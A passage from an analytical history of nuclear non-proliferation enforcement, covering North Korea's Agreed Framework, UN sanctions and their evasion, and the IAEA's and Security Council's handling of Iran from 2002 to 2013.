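Critics in the United States argued that North Korea gained far more from the bargain than it gave up. It would receive modern reactors, oil and steps towards recognition for giving up some obsolete plants and stopping work it should never have started. They feared that other governments would copy it. In Iklé's arithmetic, *C*, the cost of getting caught, would be negative, because the response to detection would leave the violator better off. The secret uranium work strengthens this objection, because it suggests that North Korea took the benefits without giving up its interest in a bomb. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* lists the Framework as the first of five agreements with North Korea that all collapsed.

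Supporters answered that the terms did not rely on trust, because inspectors would verify the freeze, and the oil and the reactor project would stop if North Korea broke it. The inspections worked as intended, since the IAEA could see that the plutonium plants were shut. Withholding aid limited what North Korea gained, since it never received the reactors, by far the most valuable item on offer. But the freeze covered only known plants, and stopping the oil in 2002 gave North Korea a reason to restart them.

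The strongest evidence for the deal is what North Korea did before and after it. The Board's finding, Resolution 825 and the loss of technical aid had not stopped the programme. The freeze stopped it within months, and after the freeze ended, North Korea reprocessed the stored fuel and restarted the reactor. Fischer notes that even the deal's critics had no credible alternative. An air strike might have set the programme back for years, but it might also have started a war.

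The critics are right that North Korea profited from a violation, but that might have been acceptable if the deal had lasted long enough for inspectors to resolve the violation. The inspectors never got into the two waste sites, so the IAEA still does not know how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992.

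## Sanctions on a state that already has nuclear weapons: North Korea since 2003

When the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council for the second time, in February 2003, the country had left the NPT but had not yet tested a nuclear weapon. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. Over the next eleven years it adopted some of the heaviest sanctions in UN history, which cut North Korea's recorded exports by about 90 percent. North Korea has since built about 60 warheads. Russia and China both voted for the sanctions but now do little to enforce them.

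### Why the Council waited until 2006

China was the main obstacle to sanctions. It supplied most of North Korea's fuel, feared that a collapse would send refugees across the border, and had resisted sanctions in the 1990s. When Council members discussed the Board's report in April 2003, they only expressed concern. The United States did not force a vote because it was invading Iraq and wanted China to help deal with North Korea. North Korea still said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

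In early April 2003, North Korea's foreign ministry also pointed to Iraq, declaring that disarmament through inspection sparks a war rather than averting one.

In July 2006 North Korea test-fired seven missiles. The Council responded with Resolution 1695, which told governments to stop missile-related trade with the country, but its sponsors dropped the reference to Chapter VII to avoid a Chinese veto. On 9 October North Korea exploded a nuclear device. Five days later the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1718, which imposed binding sanctions under Chapter VII. China had publicly warned North Korea not to carry out the test, and an explosion was harder to dispute than an analysis of waste samples.

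The Council was therefore punishing North Korea more for the test than for the safeguards violation, which inspectors had detected fourteen years earlier. Other governments had made little use of that early warning, apart from the freeze of 1994 to 2002.

### The Six-Party Talks

While the Council waited, the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas negotiated in Beijing. These Six-Party Talks began in August 2003 and produced a joint statement in September 2005. In it, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes and return to the NPT, and the United States said it did not intend to attack. The statement left the order of the steps vague, and the two governments soon disagreed about that order.

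That same month the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. The authorities in Macau froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. Other banks began to turn North Korean customers away because they feared losing access to the American financial system. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) describes how the talks stalled as North Korea protested. The dispute may have been partly a pretext, but North Korea later refused to shut its reactor until it had the money back, which suggests that the freeze hurt.

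In February 2007 North Korea agreed to close the Yongbyon plants in return for fuel oil. It recovered its $25 million in June, and in July IAEA inspectors returned and confirmed the shutdown. North Korean crews then began removing equipment so that the plants would take longer to restart. In June 2008 they blew up the reactor's cooling tower, and the government reportedly declared a stock of 37 kilograms of plutonium.

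The United States wanted to check that figure by taking samples at Yongbyon, much as inspectors had done in 1992. North Korea would not agree to this in writing, and the talks broke down over the issue in December 2008 and have not resumed. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, the Council condemned the launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested a second nuclear device the following month.

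The talks had stopped plutonium production for less than two years. They failed over how to verify what North Korea had already made, a problem the Agreed Framework had postponed. They also did not limit enrichment, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working centrifuge plant at Yongbyon.

### From luxury goods to coal and oil

The Council added sanctions after almost every major test.

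| Resolution | What prompted it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and in nuclear and missile goods, and on sales of luxury goods to North Korea; asset freezes |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second nuclear test | Ban on almost all North Korean arms exports; a Panel of Experts to investigate violations |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Third nuclear test | Limits on banking and bulk cash that could support the weapons programmes |
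| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test and a rocket launch | Ban on coal and iron exports, with a wide exemption for "livelihood purposes"; inspection of all cargo |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Annual cap on coal exports of 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million, whichever is lower |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Two intercontinental missile tests | Complete ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
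| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined oil supplies to North Korea; no new work permits for its citizens abroad |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Another intercontinental missile test | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels a year, with crude oil held to 4 million; North Korean workers abroad to go home within two years |

Until 2016 the sanctions mainly targeted the weapons programmes and the ruling elite. They banned arms sales and imports of luxury goods such as cognac, but left most of the country's trade alone. Later resolutions targeted the whole economy.

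Sanctions sharply reduced North Korea's recorded trade. KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, put the country's exports at $2.8 billion in 2016 and $243 million in 2018. Imports fell much less, from $3.7 billion to $2.6 billion, so North Korea was still finding a way to pay for most of what it had bought before. Total trade then dropped below $1 billion in 2020, largely because North Korea had closed its borders against Covid-19. By 2024 it had recovered to about $2.7 billion, still less than half the 2016 level.

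### How North Korea kept earning

These figures leave out most smuggling. Foreign tankers evade the oil caps by meeting North Korean tankers at sea, usually with tracking transponders switched off, and pumping their cargo across. North Korea also smuggles coal out. The UN Panel of Experts reported an estimate that it had shipped 3.7 million tonnes in the first eight months of 2019, much of it to Chinese barges. China had bought about 22 million tonnes in 2016, so the ban had greatly reduced the trade but not stopped it.

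AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) covers a study by a Seoul human rights group and the British research group Data Desk. In satellite images of five North Korean ports, the two groups counted 783 large ships in 2019 and 3,756 in 2025. The count includes ships carrying any cargo, so it is weak evidence about coal. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025, well below the 2019 level. The rights group calls this estimate a bare minimum because it amounts to fewer than 40 shiploads.

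The ban on overseas labour seems to have failed almost completely. In 2017 the US government estimated that about 93,000 North Koreans were working abroad and earning their government more than $500 million a year. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), a report by a monitoring team of eleven governments, puts the number at 35,600 to 101,280 and their earnings for the state in 2025 at $450 million to $800 million. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. Most work in China. Another 15,000 to 30,000 were in Russia at the end of 2025, some of them building military drones. Russia issues student visas to disguise these workers.

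The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 targeted coal, textiles and labour, and were poorly suited to stopping cyber theft, which does not require a trading partner's consent. The Panel of Experts investigated 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, with losses of about $3 billion. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. That theft was worth more than half of North Korea's recorded exports in 2016, although thieves lose some of the value when they launder it.

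### The end of the Panel of Experts

China and Russia had never enforced the sanctions strictly, but until 2017 they voted for new ones. In May 2022, after a series of missile launches, they vetoed a resolution against North Korea for the first time since the Council began sanctioning it. Russia then began buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in violation of the arms embargo it had helped to pass.

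The Panel of Experts had started to document these deliveries when Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia had wanted an expiry date for the sanctions themselves, which other members refused. The sanctions remained legally in force because they have no end date, but the Panel closed a month later.

The United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to replace the UN Panel of Experts. The team can publish without Russian or Chinese approval, and before its 2026 report it notified 35 countries so that they could respond. But the Panel had included Russian and Chinese experts and reported to the Security Council, which made its findings harder to dismiss as the work of North Korea's opponents.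 MSMT relies on its members' own information and on public sources. Its highest estimate for overseas workers is almost three times its lowest, which shows how uncertain that information can be.

Its members have added national penalties. In October 2026 the EU sanctioned North Koreans and Russian organisations that it accused of helping the weapons programmes (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). Such measures can deter companies that need European customers or banks, but Russian arms manufacturers had already lost most of that business.

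### The arsenal in late 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea had about 60 warheads in January 2026 and enough material for at least 90. That estimate has doubled since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists also puts the total at about 60. In April 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi spoke of "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026).

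All these numbers depend on estimates of nuclear material that nobody outside North Korea has been able to check. SIPRI estimates that the country had between 330 and 1,860 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025. The plutonium estimate is about 40 kilograms, only slightly more than North Korea declared in 2008, because its small reactor produces little and its nuclear tests used some up. Most of the arsenal's growth must therefore have come from enrichment, which neither the Agreed Framework nor the Six-Party Talks had brought under control.

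North Korea is still adding enrichment capacity. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* describes an IAEA report of 28 August 2026 that identified a new plant at Yongbyon with room for 28 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges). The agency also found signs that an annex at Kangson, near the capital, was operating. It has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so it relied on satellite images and on photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit to the Yongbyon plant in June.

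*North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (Van Diepen, 2026) cites an expert estimate that the new plant could produce 100 to 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. According to *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026), VERTIC, a British organisation that studies treaty verification, estimates that the plants at Yongbyon and Kangson could together produce about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. That would be about 14 significant quantities. Actual production may be lower, because North Korea could use some of the capacity to make reactor fuel.

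In November Grossi told the Board that North Korea had begun another extension to its original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

### Did the sanctions slow the programme or limit its money?

There is little evidence that the sanctions slowed the programme. Import bans probably made centrifuge parts and special metals more expensive, and without the bans North Korea might have built more plants sooner. But North Korea carried out four of its six nuclear tests between 2013 and 2017, while the Council was tightening the sanctions. Kim claims North Korea's capacity to produce weapons-grade material more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. He has reasons to exaggerate, but Van Diepen cites an independent analysis that found the claim plausible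 once the new Yongbyon plant is included.

The halt in nuclear testing after September 2017 is not strong evidence that sanctions worked either. Kim announced it in April 2018, shortly before meeting US President Donald Trump, and said North Korea no longer needed to test. Sanctions may have helped bring him to the talks, but he had also just demonstrated a much more powerful bomb and missiles that could probably reach the United States.

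The evidence that sanctions limited North Korea's income is much stronger, at least for 2017 to 2019. Exports collapsed, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States lifted the main sanctions imposed since 2016. He is unlikely to have asked for this if the sanctions had done no damage. Trump refused, partly because North Korea would have kept its enrichment plants elsewhere. That was a reasonable objection, given what the IAEA has since reported about Kangson, but the United States never obtained even a partial limit on the programme in exchange for this sanctions relief.

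The country's loss of income did not necessarily reduce spending on weapons, because a government that puts its nuclear programme first can pass the losses on to everyone else. North Korea has since found other income from hacking and from Russia, and the Bank of Korea estimates that its economy grew by 3.7 per cent in 2024. Russia's veto cannot fully explain the expansion of the arsenal, since Kim had called for an "exponential increase" in December 2022, more than a year before the veto.

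*Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) argues that pressure failed because Washington did not combine it with sustained diplomacy and realistic offers. It proposes easing some sanctions in return for a verified freeze, with full disarmament as a distant goal. The record partly supports this argument. North Korea stopped producing plutonium in 1994 and 2007 in exchange for benefits, and never because of sanctions alone. But it also pursued uranium enrichment while accepting those benefits. The first deal collapsed because that work was exposed, and the second failed because North Korea would not agree on how to verify its past production.

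A freeze would also be harder to negotiate and verify now than in 1994, when the United States was asking North Korea to stop before it had a proven weapon. The North Korean government now regards its arsenal as protection against Iraq's fate, and Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, calls the country's nuclear status "absolute". North Korea also has less need of sanctions relief while Russia and China keep trading with it. Inspectors would have to monitor enrichment plants at Yongbyon, Kangson and probably a third site, Kusong, and satellite images alone could not rule out a fourth.

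## Negotiating before reporting: Iran, 2002 to 2006

The Board found Iraq and North Korea in non-compliance within a year of the first evidence. With Iran it took more than two years, and then it waited another four months before reporting the finding to the Security Council. During that time France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) held off a report to the Security Council in return for Iran suspending uranium enrichment. Iran put no uranium into its centrifuges at Natanz between late 2003 and early 2006, but it finished the plant that would make the gas to feed them.

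### What came to light in 2002 and 2003

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak, as Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) recount in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*. In September Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, asked to see the sites. He got there in February 2003, nine days after the Board had reported North Korea for the second time.

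The IAEA described Iran's nuclear projects in *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a title it reused for many later documents on the case. At Natanz, Iran was building a pilot enrichment plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial one for more than 50,000. At Arak, it was building a plant to produce heavy water, and in May 2003 it told the IAEA that it would also build a 40-megawatt reactor there. The reactor's spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons.

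None of this construction broke Iran's safeguards agreement. Under rules dating from 1976, Iran did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and it did not have to declare a heavy water plant at all. In 1992 the Board had asked for earlier notice, but Iran agreed only during ElBaradei's visit.

The breaches concerned nuclear material. In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium without reporting it. It argued that the amount was below one "effective kilogram", a unit that counts natural uranium at a tiny fraction of its weight. The IAEA replied that this threshold only determined whether a state had to announce an import in advance, and that Iran had to report the material either way.

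Inspectors then disproved a series of Iranian statements about experiments.

| Work | What Iran first said | What it had admitted by November 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | It had tested them without nuclear material | It had tested them with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002 |
| Lasers | It had not used them for enrichment | It had worked on laser enrichment since 1991, built a pilot plant and used 30 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal |
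| Uranium conversion | It had designed its plant at Esfahan from a supplier's drawings, without testing the hardest steps | It had made nearly all the compounds involved, in kilogram amounts, between 1981 and 1993 |
| Plutonium | It had not mentioned any | It had separated a small amount between 1988 and 1992 |

Iran was required to report all this material and what it did with it, and to give the IAEA design information on the places where it did the work. Some of the experiments used uranium that Iran had earlier told the IAEA was lost in processing.

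The centrifuge tests took place at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran let inspectors into part of it in March 2003 and the rest in May, but did not allow them to take samples until August, after it had substantially altered the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted the tests, which had used 1.9 kilograms of gas. It had earlier claimed that this gas escaped through leaking valves.

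The IAEA's November 2003 report concluded that Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and had kept up a policy of concealment until the previous month. ElBaradei added that there was no evidence "to date" linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme.

### The Tehran Declaration

The Board had started mildly. In June 2003 it encouraged Iran not to put uranium into the Natanz pilot plant, but Iran put uranium into it within a week. In September the Board called on Iran to suspend enrichment and gave it until the end of October to answer the inspectors' questions.

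Washington wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council. The E3 and ElBaradei preferred a settlement, and many developing countries on the Board were reluctant to act against a state that was claiming its right to peaceful nuclear technology. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, to which Iran belonged, held 15 of the Board's 35 seats in 2005.

The three E3 foreign ministers flew to Tehran together on 21 October 2003. In the joint statement, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *Tehran Declaration* (2003), Iran promised to cooperate fully with the IAEA, sign the Additional Protocol and suspend all enrichment and reprocessing "as defined by the IAEA". The ministers offered the prospect of easier access to modern technology once they were satisfied, and said the Board should be able to resolve "the immediate situation" if Iran kept its promises. Goldschmidt explains that everyone understood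 this to mean the E3 would not seek a report in November.

The Board duly made no finding of non-compliance. In its resolution of 26 November it "strongly deplored" Iran's breaches, welcomed the suspension, and promised to meet immediately if further serious failures came to light.

The arrangement lasted about seven months. The two sides had not settled what the suspension covered, and the list Iran gave the IAEA in November 2003 left out making centrifuges domestically. They also expected different things in return. According to MEMRI, an American institute that translates Middle Eastern media, Iran complained that the Europeans had broken their side of the deal by leading the Board in criticising Iran's cooperation. In June 2004 Iran broke IAEA seals and said it would resume building centrifuges and producing uranium hexafluoride gas.

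### The Paris Agreement

In September 2004 the Board pressed Iran to halt all enrichment work before its next meeting, on 25 November. On 15 November the E3 and Iran reached a new deal that defined the suspension much more precisely than before. The UK Parliament's *Paris Agreement* (2004) lists the manufacture, import, assembly, testing and operation of centrifuges, all plutonium separation, and "all tests or production at any uranium conversion installation". Iran would maintain the suspension while the two sides negotiated a long-term agreement.

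The E3 offered to resume talks on a trade agreement with the EU and to support Iran's application to join the World Trade Organization. A final deal would add security commitments and guarantees of nuclear and economic cooperation. The E3 also accepted in writing that the suspension was voluntary and "not a legal obligation".

Iran then asked to keep 20 centrifuges running. It dropped the demand while the Board was in session, after winning softer wording in a draft resolution. Even before that change, the draft contained no deadline or penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Drops Key Demand, Agrees to Suspend Nuclear Enrichment*. The Board again declined to report Iran, although the United States insisted that the Statute required it, as Kerr notes in *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program*.

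The main weakness of the Paris Agreement was its requirement that Iran give "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. Both sides could accept this phrase because they read it differently. For the E3 it ultimately meant that Iran would give up enrichment, while Iran argued that IAEA inspections provided the guarantees. More precise drafting could not have solved this, because the two sides' aims were incompatible.

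The Europeans promised a full proposal by early August 2005. On 1 August, four days before it arrived, Iran told the IAEA that it would restart the Esfahan conversion plant. Security Council Report's *February 2006 Monthly Forecast* (2006) links the break to the new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who rejected the proposal. But Iran gave notice two days before he took office, so the decision was not his alone. Langenbach, writing for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that Iran argued conversion was not enrichment-related work. The Paris text plainly covered conversion, so Iran was breaking the deal, though not its safeguards agreement.

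### The finding and the report

The E3 now joined the United States in seeking to report Iran to the Security Council. Their first draft resolution included a report, but Russia and China wanted to keep the matter at the IAEA, so the sponsors agreed to decide on non-compliance first. On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance and left the timing of the report for later. Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) records 22 votes in favour, one against (Venezuela) and 12 abstentions (including Russia and China). India voted in favour, and Lewis (2005) noted on the blog Arms Control Wonk that Washington had pressed it hard to do so.

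The Board's resolution based the finding on the breaches set out in the November 2003 report. The Board had known about all of them for 22 months, and the resolution acknowledged "good progress" in correcting them. Security Council Report describes the non-compliance as essentially Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment and ratify the Additional Protocol. This is legally wrong, since Iran was not obliged to do either, but it explains the timing of the vote.

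The mismatch also gave Iran's defenders an argument. Spies (2007), in *Iran and The Limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, accepts that Iran concealed nuclear work but argues that its breaches did not meet the legal criteria for a report to the Council. This is hard to reconcile with the Statute, which sets no minimum level of seriousness. Still, a finding in 2003 would have been easier to defend, because the Board would have been responding to new evidence.

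ElBaradei welcomed the postponement as a chance for diplomacy. Iran banned imports from several countries that had voted for the resolution, and threatened to stop applying the Additional Protocol and even leave the NPT if the Board reported it. In November the Europeans held back again to give Russia time to promote a compromise, under which Iran would own part of an enrichment plant on Russian soil. Officials told the Arms Control Association that the Europeans calculated an Iranian refusal would help them win votes.

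In January 2006 Iran removed the seals at Natanz and resumed centrifuge research. On 30 January Russia and China agreed to support reporting Iran to the Security Council, on condition that the Council took no action until after the Board's March meeting. Egypt then delayed the vote to demand a clause aimed at Israel's nuclear weapons. The United States eventually accepted a reference to a Middle East free of all weapons of mass destruction, DW reported.

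The Board voted 27 to 3 on 4 February, with five abstentions. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen switched from abstaining to voting in favour (Iran Watch, *IAEA*, 2006). Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol within two days and resumed enriching uranium within two weeks.

### Why Iran halted its weapons work

Iran has always denied having had a nuclear weapons programme. In November 2007 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged, with high confidence, that Iran had run one and had halted it in the autumn of 2003. They defined the programme as weapon design and secret uranium conversion and enrichment, not the declared plants at Natanz and Esfahan. In December 2015 the IAEA similarly concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort until the end of 2003. Some work continued afterwards, but Findlay notes that the agency found no sign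 of any after 2009. ElBaradei's statement in November 2003 accurately described what inspectors had found, but it made Iran's record look better than it was.

The reasons for the halt are disputed. The US agencies thought Iran was responding mainly to the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its secret work. Others credit the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, which put American troops on Iran's border. The invasion also removed Saddam Hussein, who had attacked Iran in 1980 and was probably one of the main reasons it had wanted a bomb.

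The timing fits all of these explanations, and each may be partly right. But fear of invasion does not explain well why Iran held back after the United States became tied up fighting in Iraq. The agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. Fear of exposure explains this better. Iran could present enrichment as civilian work, but it had no civilian excuse for designing a warhead, and inspectors were taking samples across the country.

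"Halt" may also be too strong. Documents that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 suggest that officials meant to close the programme as a single organisation while keeping its scientists together and continuing some research under other names.

### Was the delay worth it?

The best evidence for the European approach is how little Iran's centrifuge operations advanced. In August 2003 Iran was testing a cascade of ten machines at Natanz. In mid-February 2006, after the suspension had ended, it was again feeding uranium into a cascade of ten. Iran had originally planned to fill the pilot plant by the end of 2003 and start installing machines in the commercial plant in early 2005. Without the suspension, it might well have missed those dates, but it would very likely have made some progress. Inspectors also had the wider access of the Additional Protocol for just over two years, and lost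 it as soon as the Board reported Iran.

Critics can quote a speech by Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, published in 2005 and excerpted in USIP's *Rouhani in his own words*. He said Iran had agreed to suspend work only where it had no technical problems, and had used the "calm environment" of the talks to complete the Esfahan plant. Rouhani was defending himself against hardliners who thought he had conceded too much, so he had reason to exaggerate. His claim about the suspension does not fit the centrifuges, which Iran had only begun to operate when it suspended work on them.

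He was right about Esfahan. The Arms Control Association reported in 2005 that the plant had produced 6,800 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, although a diplomat said Iran was still struggling to make gas pure enough to enrich. That amount contains about 33 kilograms of uranium-235, and centrifuges cannot recover all of it, so the batch was enough for one bomb at most. The working plant mattered more than the first batch, because Iran could now supply Natanz without foreign help.

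Iran also learned from the delay that it could postpone a report by making a new promise. Young-Stewart (2017), in *How Effective Are IAEA Safeguards?*, credits the talks with a partial suspension but thinks the late finding had profound consequences. The Board's restraint is easiest to defend in November 2003, when Iran had just made large concessions. It is much harder to defend a year later, when Iran had broken IAEA seals and the Board still chose not to report it in return for another voluntary suspension.

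The Board could also have made the finding in 2003 and reported it for information only, as it did with Libya four months later. That would have settled the legal question and left the E3 free to negotiate. But Iran might have ended its cooperation in response, as it did in 2006. The United States would probably not have accepted the same treatment for Iran, which intended to keep enriching uranium, as for Libya, which was giving up its whole programme.

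Reporting Iran to the Security Council earlier would have put real pressure on it only with Russian and Chinese support, which was unlikely in 2003. Both countries still abstained when the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. They agreed to a report only in January 2006, after Iran had resumed centrifuge research while Russia was still trying to arrange a compromise.

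## Sanctions joined to negotiation: Iran, 2006 to 2015

After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, the Council's five permanent members and Germany (the P5+1) set out to tighten sanctions until Iran suspended uranium enrichment, while offering it reactors, fuel and trade if it did. Iran kept enriching. Nine years after the Council first ordered it to stop, the July 2015 agreement between Iran and the P5+1 allowed it to continue within strict limits.

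### What the Council imposed and what it left out

On 6 June 2006 the EU's foreign policy chief, Javier Solana, brought Tehran an offer from the six governments. According to Britain's ambassador, in the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006), it included help with light-water reactors, binding fuel guarantees and a procedure for reviewing the suspension of enrichment once Iran had restored confidence. Iran asked for more time to reply, but the Security Council adopted Resolution 1696 on 31 July without waiting.

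The resolution made compulsory a suspension that the Paris Agreement had treated as voluntary. The Council acted under Article 40 of the UN Charter, which covers provisional measures. Iran still argued that Article IV of the NPT protected its right to enrich, but the Carnegie Endowment (2006) pointed out that the resolution superseded this argument, whatever its merits. From August 2006, Iran was therefore defying the Council by running plants that its safeguards agreement allowed.

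The Council then adopted four resolutions imposing sanctions. The dates, votes and most of the contents in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

| Resolution | Vote | Main additions | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 (31 July 2006) | 14 to 1 (Qatar against) | Binding demand to suspend enrichment and reprocessing | Automatic sanctions if Iran missed the 31 August deadline |
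| 1737 (23 December 2006) | 15 to 0 | Ban on supplying listed nuclear and missile goods; asset freezes; suspension extended to heavy-water projects | Travel ban on named officials; limits on Russian fuel for the Bushehr power reactor |
| 1747 (24 March 2007) | 15 to 0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; asset freezes on 28 more people and organisations | Oil sanctions; travel ban |
| 1803 (3 March 2008) | 14 to 0 (Indonesia abstained) | Travel ban on some officials; calls for vigilance over Iranian banks and for inspection of suspect cargo | Binding measures against two large banks, Melli and Saderat |
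| 1929 (9 June 2010) | 12 to 2 (Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstained) | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons; ban on work on nuclear-capable missiles; more asset freezes; a panel of experts | Full arms embargo; ban on new energy investment |

Russia and China account for most of the last column. RFE/RL reported that the United States and the E3 had wanted Resolution 1696 to trigger sanctions automatically. Russia and China pressed for more flexibility, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council adopts weakened Iran resolution* (2006), and the final text required a further decision. Kerr's *UN Security Council Sanctions Iran* compares Resolution 1737 with its October draft, which could have stopped Russia from fuelling the reactor it was building at Bushehr. The Russian ambassador said the aim was to limit Iran's ability to build weapons and bring it back to negotiations, not to punish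 it.

European governments had interests to protect too. Dawn reported that Russia and China had blocked oil sanctions and a travel ban, while the Europeans had kept export credit guarantees for their own companies out of the text.

From Resolution 1737 onwards, the Council promised to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment, and to end them once it had complied in full. Iraq had never had a reliable promise of this kind. But Iran would have had to stop enriching before negotiations began, with no assurance that it could ever resume.

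### Why Russia supported the 2010 sanctions

The Security Council imposed no new sanctions on Iran for more than two years after March 2008. Resolution 1835, adopted that September, only repeated the Council's earlier demands. Pikayev (2010), in *Why Russia Supported Sanctions Against Iran*, attributes the pause partly to Russia's anger at American criticism of its war with Georgia in August 2008.

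Russia's relations with Washington then improved. In May 2010 President Barack Obama resubmitted to Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement that Russia wanted, and the United States lifted sanctions on several Russian organisations. Iran had also given Russia reasons to lose patience by rejecting Russian offers to enrich its uranium and by admitting in September 2009 that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, near Qom. Russia had less to lose than many assumed, since its trade with Iran was worth only about $3 billion a year, roughly a tenth of its trade with Turkey.

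Russia still limited what the Council could do. That spring, Security Council Report's *Iran* (2010) described a draft that contained a full arms embargo and a ban on new investment in Iranian energy. The final text banned sales of tanks, combat aircraft, warships, missiles and other heavy weapons but only called for restraint over other arms, so the Arms Control Association's summary is wrong to call it a complete embargo. Russia reportedly insisted on a list of weapons so that it could still deliver the S-300 air defence system it had sold to Iran. In *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Spokesperson Remarks on United Nations Security Council Resolution* (2010), the Russian Foreign Ministry took credit for keeping out language that would have allowed "crippling" sanctions.

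Brazil and Turkey voted against the resolution because they thought the deal they had reached with Iran on 17 May was a better approach. They had persuaded Iran to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The IAEA had proposed a similar swap the previous October, but by the May deal Iran's production had reached 2,427 kilograms, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 2* (2010), up from 1,808 in November. The swap would have left Iran with more than 1,200 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran had also begun enriching to nearly 20 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and the swap did not require it to stop.

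Brazil's ambassador complained that the American, French and Russian reply to the proposal had arrived only hours before the vote. The complaint was fair, but an earlier reply would not have resolved the disagreement over enrichment.

### Banks, oil and insurance

The Council never banned purchases of Iranian oil, Iran's main source of foreign currency. The United States and the EU targeted these purchases on their own, using two passages in the preamble to Resolution 1929, which the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010) prints in full. One noted a "potential connection" between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear work. The other recalled the need for vigilance over transactions with Iranian banks, including the central bank.

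These passages imposed no duties, and the Council had not authorised an oil embargo. The United States and the EU acted under their own laws. But the resolutions allowed them to present their measures as support for a binding demand that Russia and China had also approved. This helped European leaders to justify the cost to their own companies, and helped Japan and South Korea to adopt financial sanctions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recorded that, on the day of the vote, the American congressman Howard Berman urged the EU and others to "build on" the resolution.

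Russia objected that its partners were placing themselves above the Council, and threatened to retaliate if American sanctions hit Russian companies. The resolution stated that it did not compel governments to go beyond its measures, but it did not forbid them to do so.

The main measures followed over the next three years:

- In July 2010 Congress threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they did business with blacklisted Iranian banks. The EU banned new investment in Iranian oil and gas, which the Council had declined to do.
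- On 31 December 2011 Obama signed a law extending the threat to anyone who paid for oil through Iran's central bank. It exempted countries that had "significantly reduced" their purchases, as the Rhodium Group explains.
- In January 2012 the EU agreed to stop importing Iranian oil by July. It also barred European companies from insuring tankers that carried it.
- In March 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company that runs the main messaging network for international bank transfers, disconnected about 30 Iranian banks on EU orders.
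- From February 2013 American law required most buyers to hold their oil payments in local accounts, which Iran could use only for approved trade with that country.

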